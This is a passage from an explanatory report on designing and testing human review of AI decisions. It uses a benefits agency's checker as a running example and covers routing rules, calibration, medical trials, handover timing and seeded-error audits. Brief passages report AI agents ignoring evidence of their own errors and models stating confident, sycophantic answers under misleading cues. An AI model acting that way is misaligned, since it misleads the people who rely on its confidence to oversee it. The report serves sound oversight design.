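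Overrides based on values need a different test, because they can't be checked against the right answer in the file. The caseworker should be able to state the reason as a rule, apply it to everyone in the same position, and point to some authority for using it. If a caseworker makes an exception for one family with a sick child but not for the next, the child's illness was probably not the real reason. If many caseworkers keep making the same exception, the agency should consider changing the eligibility rule.

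Large differences between reviewers who see similar cases are another warning sign. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the AI's alarms and others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients or access to information differed greatly, they can't all have been right. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of alarms in the first year and 12 percent in the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually correct or stopped checking them, and the rejection rate would fall in either case.

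Later evidence can help show whether an override was correct, but the facts may have changed since the decision. Some patients in that study had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot and the AI had found none, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54 percent of the repeat scans that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime. An agency that rechecks an applicant's income months after an override has the same problem, so it should establish what the income was on the day of the decision.

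It will also need many overrides. If 30 of the hasty reviewer's 75 overrides were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 51 percent. That is enough to rule out pure chance, but not quite enough to show that the overrides do more harm than good.

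## Choosing which cases go to a person

Under selective automation, an agency sends caseworkers only the files on which the checker is unreliable and leaves the rest to the checker. This saves staff time. It can also prevent errors, because when the checker is almost certainly right, a reviewer who overrides it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

Suppose the checker gives a confidence score with each answer, and it is right on 98 percent of the 700 applications with the highest scores. It makes 14 errors there and its other 86 among the remaining 300 applications, where it is about 71 percent accurate. Review would reduce errors among the 700 only if the reviewer's catch rate were more than 49 times their wrongful override rate. Among the 300, the catch rate would only have to be more than about 2.5 times as high.

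The careful and hasty reviewers from the earlier calculations would both do better if they read fewer files.

| Wrong decisions in 1,000 | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 100 |
| Review of every file | 68 | 115 |
| Review of the 300 uncertain files | 61 | 85 |

The hasty reviewer makes the checker's results worse by reading every file but improves them by reading only the uncertain ones. These figures assume that each reviewer's two rates are the same for both groups of files, which is doubtful. Errors in difficult files may be harder to spot. But people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, and 29 percent of the uncertain answers are wrong, compared with 10 percent of all answers.

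### The rule for sending a case

The basic rule comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for when a program should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejection. In that version, the program should reject a case when its chance of being wrong is greater than the rejection penalty divided by the error penalty. If the rejection penalty is a twentieth of the error penalty, the program should answer only when it has at least a 95 percent chance of being right.

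Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same cost, however well or badly a person then handles it. Later work on "learning to defer", which Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, trace back to Chow's problem, also considers who will receive the case. If *a* is the AI's chance of being right on a case, *h* is the person's chance, and *k* is the cost of review divided by the cost of an error, the case should go to the person when

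*h* − *k* > *a*.

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $200, *k* is 0.01. The agency should send a file to a caseworker whenever the caseworker's chance of getting it right is more than one percentage point higher than the checker's. If an error costs $20, the gap has to be more than ten points.

Under this rule, the checker's uncertainty isn't enough to justify a review. If the checker and the caseworker each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a file, the agency would pay for a review that isn't expected to improve accuracy. It would do better to have the caseworker phone the applicant, which raises *h*.

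The rule should also change when some errors are worse than others. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, a refusal with 96 percent confidence has the same expected harm as an approval with 88 percent confidence. The agency should therefore require more confidence to automate a refusal than to automate an approval.

### What routing adds to a 90 percent accurate system

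Now suppose caseworkers decide the 300 uncertain applications themselves and get 85 percent of them right. Overall accuracy is then

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 85% = 94.1%.

Errors fall from 100 to 59, and caseworkers see only 30 percent of the files. At $2 a file, the agency pays $600 to avoid 41 errors, or less than $15 each, compared with $62.50 when the careful reviewer reads every file. Deciding a file from scratch probably takes longer than reviewing a suggestion, but even at nine minutes a file, each avoided error would cost about $44.

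Almost all of this gain comes from picking the right files. Suppose the same caseworkers would get 95 percent of the 700 easier applications right. If they decided all 1,000, they would make 80 errors, which is more than if they left the easier ones to the checker, because the checker is more accurate on those. If the agency gave them 300 files chosen at random and automated the rest, there would be 94 errors, hardly fewer than with no review.

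These caseworkers are 92 percent accurate overall, but the agency needs to know how accurate they are on the uncertain files. If they got only 71 percent of those right, the agency would gain nothing by sending the files to them. The British arbitrators who overruled the AI on women with cancer show how much worse people can do on the cases that a routing system sends them. The 14 errors among the automated files would also remain, so even perfect caseworkers couldn't raise overall accuracy above 98.6 percent.

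### An experiment with five arrangements

In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether statements were true, and worked out which statements each should decide. Their method uses *x*, the AI's probability that a statement is true, adjusted to be well calibrated, and V(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing *x*. The AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *x* is 0.8, answering "true" will be right 80 percent of the time, so a person should decide only if V(0.8) is above 80 percent.

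Perfectly rational people would never do worse than the AI here, since they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing to add. Automation can outperform people assisted by the AI only because real people give its advice too little weight.

To estimate V(*x*), the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024 and had each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw the AI's probability, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20. They got 73.5 percent right, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 percent, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. When its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better by following the AI.

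The best arrangement was therefore to automate the statements outside that range and give the rest to people. In September 2024, the researchers tested this and four other arrangements on about 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including automated ones.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
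|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal from the AI | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI's view | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
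| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |

Selective automation did better than full automation. It also did better than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and took less than half as much of their time. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A probability near 50 percent is little help in deciding a case. When people decided every case, the AI's help added about 3.5 points, but much of that gain came from cases that selective automation leaves to the AI.

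Combining the AI's probabilities with people's own assessments in a more elaborate way wouldn't have helped much either. The researchers calculated that a statistical model using both would have been right 75.3 percent of the time.

For the benefits agency, this suggests giving caseworkers the uncertain files without the checker's answer, so that they cannot copy it. The agency might lose almost no accuracy by doing so. But the participants were members of the public checking general knowledge, and caseworkers may benefit more or less than they did from seeing the checker's answer. An agency that already runs a suggestion system could estimate its own V(*x*) by establishing the right answers for a sample of past files. The method predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within about two percentage points, although its assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability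 they see was not exactly true.

The researchers also used V(*x*) to estimate what a better model would change. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was correct on 86.4 percent of the statements when it could search the web. With Sol, the best arrangement would send 13.9 percent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and would be 86.7 percent accurate. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83 percent.

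Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139 and prevent three or four errors. At $2 a judgment, preventing each error would cost roughly $70 to $90, so review would be worthwhile only if errors were fairly expensive. The estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, but the researchers didn't test this. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 percent, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

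An agency shouldn't conclude that people have nothing to add just because a system is nearly 90 percent accurate. Sol could search the same web as the participants, but the checker can't phone an applicant. V(*x*) would therefore be higher for a caseworker who can.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of routing in medicine used an AI risk score to set how many radiologists read each case. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported or standard breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the AI group, software gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the X-rays that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Radiologists saw the score, and for scores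 of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but they always made the final decision.

The scores sorted the women well by cancer risk. In an analysis of the first 80,000 participants, only 7 percent of the women in the AI group scored 10, but they had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | X-rays read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
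| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The last column counts each X-ray once, even if two radiologists read it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of interval cancers, the result that took longest to collect. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

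| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| X-ray readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The difference in interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, could be due to chance. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent. It succeeded narrowly, since the results are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase.

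Routing explains the saved readings, but it probably doesn't explain all the extra cancers found, because the software also showed radiologists where to look. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to make readers more suspicious of high-risk X-rays and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. In MASAI, people received the cases where the AI's output was most informative, unlike in the fact-checking experiment, where it added almost nothing on the cases people received. But the trial didn't test routing without the marks and scores, so it can't show how much each contributed.

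Some of the extra detection may also be unhelpful. Screening found 68 cancers in the AI group that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group, and some such cancers would never have caused harm. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all worked at one center with one AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective trials, which found 4 and 14 percent more cancers with AI. It advises against averaging the three because they tested different uses of AI.

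Applying Chow's rule to the low-risk group might extend this arrangement. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads about 50 X-rays an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer takes about 100 hours among women with scores of 1 to 7, but a little over 4 hours among women with scores of 8 or 9. A program with too few radiologists might find more cancers by leaving the low-risk X-rays to the software, where the law allows it, and spending the radiologists' time elsewhere. However, a single radiologist who knew the score was low may have missed some cancers in this group, so the true number was probably higher than the six found. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening.

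### Systems that are equally accurate but harder to route

MASAI worked because most cancers were in the group that the software scored as riskiest. If an AI system makes many of its errors with high confidence, those errors stay among the automated cases, where no reviewer sees them. A system's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it has this problem.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records. One type of question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence level below which a person would take over, and tested it on the other half. They required statistical evidence that at least 76 percent of the final verdicts would be correct.

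| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half of cases with the highest confidence | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases sent to a person to meet the target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 70.9 percent accurate overall and only 74.5 percent accurate on its more confident half. It also used just five confidence levels, so the researchers couldn't find a suitable cutoff and had to send every case to a person.

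The share of cases that need review depends partly on where a system's confidence levels fall. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and its confidence was more informative, but it needed review in 61.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax. This was because the nearest cutoff available for Qwen was much stricter than the target required. An agency comparing two systems should therefore look at several accuracy targets.

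A more serious limitation is that no people took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would decide 90 percent of their cases correctly. They also calculated that, for an arrangement to pass its test, reviewers would need to be right at least 67.7 percent of the time with Sonnet 5 and at least 80.5 percent with GPT-5.4. Doctors in the experiments described earlier often failed to correct wrong suggestions, so an agency shouldn't assume 90 percent accuracy from its reviewers without measuring it.

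The agency should also set its cutoff cautiously, because a cutoff that just reaches the target on past files may have done so by luck. When Chatrath and colleagues aimed exactly at each target in choosing cutoffs, 46 percent of the arrangements passed the test on new cases, compared with 95 percent when they aimed five points higher.

### Poor calibration and changed inputs

Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ordering. Suppose the checker reports 99 percent confidence on answers that are right 90 percent of the time, and 90 percent confidence on answers that are right 70 percent of the time. Its confidence figures are too high, but they still rank the more reliable answers first. The agency can check a sample of files at each confidence level and replace the reported figure with the share of answers that were right. Agarwal and colleagues did much the same with GPT-4o, sorting its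 answers into 200 groups by raw score. But if wrong answers have the same scores as right ones, no such correction can separate them.

Calibration can also be good on average but poor for particular groups. An answer with a score of 95 might be right 98 percent of the time for employees and 60 percent of the time for the self-employed. A single cutoff of 90 would then let both groups' files skip human review, including the self-employed files that most need it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cutoff for each type of answer. The agency could use different cutoffs for approvals and refusals, and also for different groups of applicants, if it has enough checked files to set each cutoff reliably.

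Even a well-chosen cutoff can stop working when the inputs change. Suppose a new housing allowance starts appearing on payslips, and the checker wrongly counts it as income while its confidence scores stay as high as usual. If its accuracy on the 700 automated files falls from 98 to 93 percent, it makes 49 errors there instead of 14. Total errors rise from 59 to 94, and most of the benefit of routing disappears.

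Caseworkers might not notice the new errors, because they never see those files and their own queue could look the same as before. The agency can find such errors only if someone also checks a random sample of the automated files. Chatrath and colleagues recommend testing the whole arrangement again whenever the AI system, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles change significantly.

### Cases that reach a person too late

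The food assistance checker gives one answer per file, so the agency can route the file before taking any action. When an AI system deals with someone over several steps, the agency also has to decide when a person should take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this question at Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba. In August 2024, the company randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard requests. They still handled all other chats themselves.

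A monitoring program passed a chat to the worker if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or if the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. The researchers compared 11,069 chats that the agent handled, at least at first, with similar chats that other workers handled from start to finish.

| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Length | Customers who made contact again | Rating out of 5 |
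|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Never | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Human intervention worked well for technical problems but badly after the program had detected frustration. In those chats, customers were more likely to contact the company again about the same problem, and their ratings fell by almost a point. The workers who took over also replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution than workers who took over for other reasons.

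Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference. The program usually detected frustration late in a chat, when workers may have felt they could do little to help. Technical problems and interventions by workers came earlier. But the researchers didn't randomly vary when the handover happened. Chats that ended in frustration may have involved harder problems or angrier customers from the start, and the comparison chats can't fully rule this out.

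Routing by expected errors can also miss dissatisfaction that errors don't cause. Ratings were much lower for the chats that never reached a person, even though those chats were no more likely to need further help. Customers may have disliked dealing with the agent even when it solved their problem. Unexpectedly, ratings rose by 0.09 points for the chats that the agent didn't handle, apparently because workers could give those customers more attention.

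Waiting for visible trouble before sending a case to a person may be a poor rule for AI agents more generally. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyze 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it.

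For the benefits agency, an appeal is a late handover of this kind, so the agency should choose which cases go to a person by looking for signs present when the application arrives, such as a missing payslip or income that varies from month to month.

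## Designing the review and testing it

The agency also has to decide what caseworkers see first when they open a file, how long they get to review it, and what happens if they disagree with the checker. Researchers have tested several ways to help people review better. Some helped in some experiments, but none has worked reliably enough for an agency to adopt without testing it on its own staff.

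### Judgment before suggestion

*Cognitive forcing* means making the reviewer record a judgment before the AI's suggestion appears. A caseworker who has already written "eligible" has read the payslips and has something to compare with the checker's "not eligible". The EDPS says recording a judgment first can reduce automation bias. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI in software security, cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing made people less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't.

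Cognitive forcing, which here meant having people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, failed in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues expected the participants who answered first to resist wrong suggestions better. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, this group got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the participants who saw the AI's answer first. The participants who answered first went wrong by giving up correct answers when the AI disagreed. With only 24 people in each group, the gap alone could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that cognitive forcing didn't help than that it did harm.

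Reviewers sometimes correct their own errors after seeing an AI's answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. Individual physicians corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their initial errors, but they also abandoned some correct diagnoses. The agency might get more of these corrections by asking caseworkers who switch to the checker's answer to name the document that persuaded them.

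The main drawback of cognitive forcing is the time it takes, since a caseworker who must record a judgment has to work out every file. It is therefore most suitable for the uncertain files that routing sends to a person. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could also preserve diagnostic skill. In addition, it gives the agency two answers per file, which show what the caseworker thought alone and how often caseworkers changed their minds in each direction.

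### Showing how confident the system is

Reviewers can use their time better if they know which suggestions are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation.

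Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the color. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. For example, if ChatGPT were usually right 90 percent of the time, ratings of 95, 85 and 75 would average 85 and turn the light red.

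The physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered about half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The score covers the three sound recommendations as well as the three flawed ones, so it isn't a catch rate. A bigger concern for the agency is that the researchers inserted the errors. Inserted errors may be much easier for other models to detect than a model's own mistakes, especially if the other models tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that language models' errors become more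 alike as the models improve, so the light might often be green on genuine errors.

The agency should display confidence figures that it has corrected against its own files, as it would for routing. Asking the model how sure it is would take less work, but it can fail. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that when prompts contained a misleading cue from an apparent authority, the models' average stated confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

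Even an accurate display draws attention away from some errors. In the routing example, the checker was right on 98 percent of the 700 files where it was most confident. If those files showed a green light, caseworkers would probably miss most of the 14 errors among them. The agency would do better to automate those files openly than to pay for a review of them.

### Explanations and independent evidence

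The EDPS recommends systems that explain their decisions, but the studies it cites have mixed findings on how explanations affect reviewers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and there is a reward for being right. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people rely on the AI too much.

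The disagreement probably arises because only some explanations are easy to check. "Refused because the March payslip shows $2,900 and the limit for this household is $2,600" gives the caseworker two numbers to look up. "Refused because the income pattern is inconsistent with eligibility" sounds equally reasonable whether the refusal is right or wrong. The law students who caught most of their assistant's mistakes had explanations that were easy to check.

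An explanation that the caseworker can check still covers only what the system took into account. If the checker missed a second page showing that $500 of the March income was a one-off bonus, its explanation will be accurate about the first page and leave out the second. The caseworker therefore needs the original documents, and preferably a source that the checker didn't use, such as a phone call to the applicant or the employer.

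Ghanem argues that reviewers become less independent of a machine as they read its output and adopt its assumptions. Ghanem cites a study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it was secure. This is a reason for the agency to show reviewers the documents first, and the checker's answer and explanation on a later screen. But the agency shouldn't show them everything it has, because the EDPS warns that too much information also makes review worse.

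### Time, caseload and freedom to refuse

These measures won't help a caseworker who has no time to check the files. In Lijo's model, the best checking time for a 90 percent accurate system was about 12 minutes a file. Two caseworkers who each have 30 hours a week for review could give 12 minutes to each of 300 files or 3.6 minutes to each of 1,000. Without a cap on caseload, review time can fall from 12 minutes to 3.6 without anyone deciding that it should. With a cap of 150 files a week per caseworker, managers facing a longer queue would have to hire someone, route fewer files to review or accept a delay.

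A minimum time per file is harder to get right. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes much less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offense. A single minimum would waste time on easy files and might still be too short for hard ones. Locking the "accept" button for two minutes also doesn't ensure that the caseworker reads the file. Review times are probably more useful as a warning sign. If caseworkers take a third as long as senior staff need for the same files, either the caseload is too high or the caseworkers aren't properly reviewing the files. The EDPS also cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

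Caseworkers must also be free to disagree with the AI. The EDPS says that reviewers can exercise their power over a system only if they don't fear consequences for overriding it. Allan Tucker, an AI professor at Brunel University of London, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may seem less risky.

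The agency can reduce this imbalance by treating a wrong acceptance as seriously as a wrong override, and by making it take the same effort to accept as to override. If an override requires a written reason and an acceptance takes one click, a tired caseworker will accept. The agency needs the reasons because they help it tell good overrides from bad ones, but it could ask for a line of explanation for acceptances too, either all of them or a random sample.

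Letting reviewers override an AI system doesn't ensure that they do it well. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If an agency mainly praises its staff for keeping spending down, most of their overrides may turn approvals into refusals.

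### Combining separate judgments by a fixed rule

A caseworker who never sees the checker's answer can't defer to it. The agency could have the caseworker and the checker decide separately, then combine their answers with a formula.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had given for 2,133 written cases on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Their formula gave one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. It then multiplied the points by a weight based on how accurate that model, or doctors in general, had been on other cases.

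Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only a blood clot. Pneumonia gets 1.2 points. The blood clot gets 0.6 from the model and 1 from the doctor, for a total of 1.6, so the doctor's diagnosis wins even though the model is usually more accurate. If the doctor had listed only asthma, pneumonia would have won.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's list improved every model's results. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time. When both were wrong, they were less likely to have chosen the same diagnosis. The correct diagnosis therefore got points from both lists, while wrong ones got a few points each.

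This result is better than in most experiments where people see the AI's advice, but much of the improvement may not carry over to food assistance. A caseworker and a checker who both get an application wrong always give the same wrong answer, because the decision is yes or no, while a doctor can choose among thousands of wrong diagnoses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* says the advantage applies particularly to open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions. With only two yes-or-no votes, a formula that gives the checker more weight will always produce the checker's answer, so the caseworker's vote has no effect.

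The agency would therefore need to weigh how confident each of them is, or bring in someone else. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another expert only when the first disagrees with the AI or is unsure. That resembles the three-judge arrangement that cut errors to 2.8 percent when the judges' errors were independent.

The researchers also combined the diagnoses afterwards, so no doctor or patient acted on the results. They think the gains are probably an upper limit, because editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out many simple ones. Adding a physician helped the best model least, and current models are much better than those in the study. A fixed rule also needs an exception for a caseworker who has learned something new, such as by phone, because the weights come from cases where nobody had such information.

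### Testing before anyone relies on the review

The agency can begin without risk to applicants by recording the checker's answers, but showing them to no one, while caseworkers decide applications as usual. Senior staff then establish the right answers for a sample of files. The sample should include files on which the caseworker and the checker agreed, because an audit of disagreements alone would miss the errors they share.

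The silent run shows how accurate the caseworkers and the checker are separately. To measure them together, the agency can give copies of the same files to caseworkers who do see the suggestions. These should be different caseworkers, because someone who has already decided a file may remember it. The numbers in the table are invented, but each row is a plausible result.

| Caseworkers alone | Checker alone | Caseworkers with the checker | Fewest errors |
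|---|---|---|---|
| 150 wrong in 1,000 | 100 | 70 | Suggestion system |
| 150 | 100 | 115 | Decision system |
| 60 | 100 | 75 | No AI |

The checker alone makes 100 errors, fewer than the 115 that caseworkers make with it in the second row. An agency that tested only caseworkers with and without the checker would miss this and call the result a success, because errors fall from 150 to 115.

### Seeded errors

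A short trial doesn't show how well caseworkers will do after six months of mostly correct suggestions, so the agency also has to measure their catch rate during normal work. This takes more files than most people expect, because only the files that the checker got wrong say anything about the catch rate. To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m* with 95 percent confidence, the number of wrong suggestions needed is about

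1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*².

Estimating a catch rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points requires 96 wrong suggestions. To find that many, senior staff would have to audit about 960 files if the checker is 90 percent accurate, or about 9,600 if it is 99 percent accurate. At nine minutes a file, the first audit takes 144 hours and the second takes 1,440, most of a working year for one person. Halving the margin to 5 points would require four times as many files.

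The agency can avoid this problem by using *seeded errors*, which are suggestions it knows are wrong and places in the queue. Ninety-six of them provide as many wrong suggestions as an audit of 9,600 files, and nobody has to search for them.

Airport security has long used this method. Software called Threat Image Projection adds images of fictional threats, such as weapons, to X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught or missed each one. Real weapons are so rare that an airport could hardly estimate its catch rate from them, but the projected ones provide a steady supply of cases with a known answer. The EDPS gives this as an example of how to keep reviewers alert. It also cites research suggesting that people who see a system fail during training are less prone to automation bias. Seeded errors would give the agency's caseworkers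 some of the feedback they otherwise rarely get.

The software must stop a seeded error from taking effect if the caseworker accepts it. The simplest method is to use copies of closed files for which senior staff have already established the right answer. The seeded errors should resemble the checker's real mistakes, in roughly the same proportions. If most of the real mistakes involve self-employed applicants and most of the seeded ones involve a misread payslip, the measured catch rate will be too high.

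Ghanem proposes a ratio for detecting this problem but doesn't test it in the paper. The ratio is the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses divided by the share of seeded errors that they miss. If an ordinary audit finds that caseworkers miss 60 percent of the checker's own errors, but they miss only 40 percent of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5. Either the seeded errors are too obvious, or the caseworkers have the same blind spots as the checker. In both cases, the true catch rate is closer to 40 percent than to the 60 percent implied by the seeded errors.

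Adding errors can also distort the catch rate the test is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the agency adds 25 seeded files to 1,000 ordinary ones each month, it will have 100 in four months. With a 90 percent accurate checker, this raises the share of wrong suggestions from 10 to about 12 percent, which probably makes little difference. With a 99 percent accurate checker, it raises the share from 1 to 3.4 percent, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the real one. Adding five a month would raise the share only to 1.5 percent, but the agency would need 20 months to reach 100.

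The result applies to the team as a whole. A caseworker who catches 5 out of 10 seeded errors could plausibly have a true catch rate from 24 to 76 percent, so the agency shouldn't judge individuals on so few errors.

### Comparing overrides with errors and setting a minimum

The share of suggestions that caseworkers override is much easier to track, because the software already records it. According to Ghanem, a caseworker who has changed none of the last 500 suggestions from a checker that is wrong on 10 percent of files is not reviewing them, even if the official process requires it.

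A normal override rate is much less informative. The careful, hasty and random reviewers in the earlier examples changed 68, 75 and 70 answers in 1,000, but only the careful reviewer reduced errors, while the other two added to them. The agency can use override rates to find people who accept or reject nearly everything, but it needs seeded errors and audits to assess everyone else.

An ordinary audit can measure the wrongful override rate because correct suggestions are plentiful. Among 1,000 audited files, about 900 will have correct suggestions. If caseworkers wrongly overrode 2 percent of those, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

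Before the test begins, the agency should use its costs to calculate and write down the catch rate below which it will stop treating review as a safeguard. Suppose review costs $2 a file, an average error costs $100, and caseworkers wrongly override 2 percent of correct suggestions. Reviewing 1,000 files costs $2,000, so review must reduce errors by at least 20 to cover its cost. Wrongly overriding 2 percent of the 900 correct suggestions adds 18 errors, so caseworkers must catch at least 38 of the checker's 100 errors, a catch rate of 38 percent.

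If caseworkers catch 48 of 96 seeded errors, the true rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent, so the review passes. If they catch 43, the measured rate of 45 percent is above the minimum, but the true rate could be as low as 35 percent, so the agency should keep testing before it relies on the review.

The agency should also decide in advance what it will do if the review fails. By the time the results arrive, managers will have hired reviewers and told the public about them, and will be tempted to explain a bad result away. The agency might lower the caseload, send fewer files to review, or go back to having caseworkers decide alone. If it keeps the checker running in the meantime, it should ask whether the checker would be acceptable making decisions on its own, because without effective review that is close to what it is doing. The agency should repeat the whole test whenever it changes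 the checker.

### Whether reviewers get worse over time

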